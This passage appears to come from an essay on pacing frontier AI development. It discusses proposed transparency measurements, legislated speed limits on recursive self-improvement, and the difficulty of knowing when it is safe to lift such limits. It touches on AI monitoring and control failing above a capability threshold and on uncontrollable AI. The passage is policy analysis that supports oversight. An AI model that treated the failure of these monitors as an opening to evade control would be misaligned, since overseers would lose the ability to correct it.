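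Outsiders would also need to see whether companies comply. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls for legislation with embedded evaluators and speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, so he wants companies to cross the range of compute more slowly.

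The condition for lifting a limit is probably the weakest part of all these proposals. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will find out soon. Even if developers built a better monitor, they would have tested it on models below the limit and would be relying on it above. A limit can justify the limited-range assumption only if it starts before existing methods break down and lasts until new ones are ready. Christiano writes that nobody has any idea when monitoring and control will break down, and he thinks that delaying uncontrollable AI by even four years would be very hard, and less likely than not.
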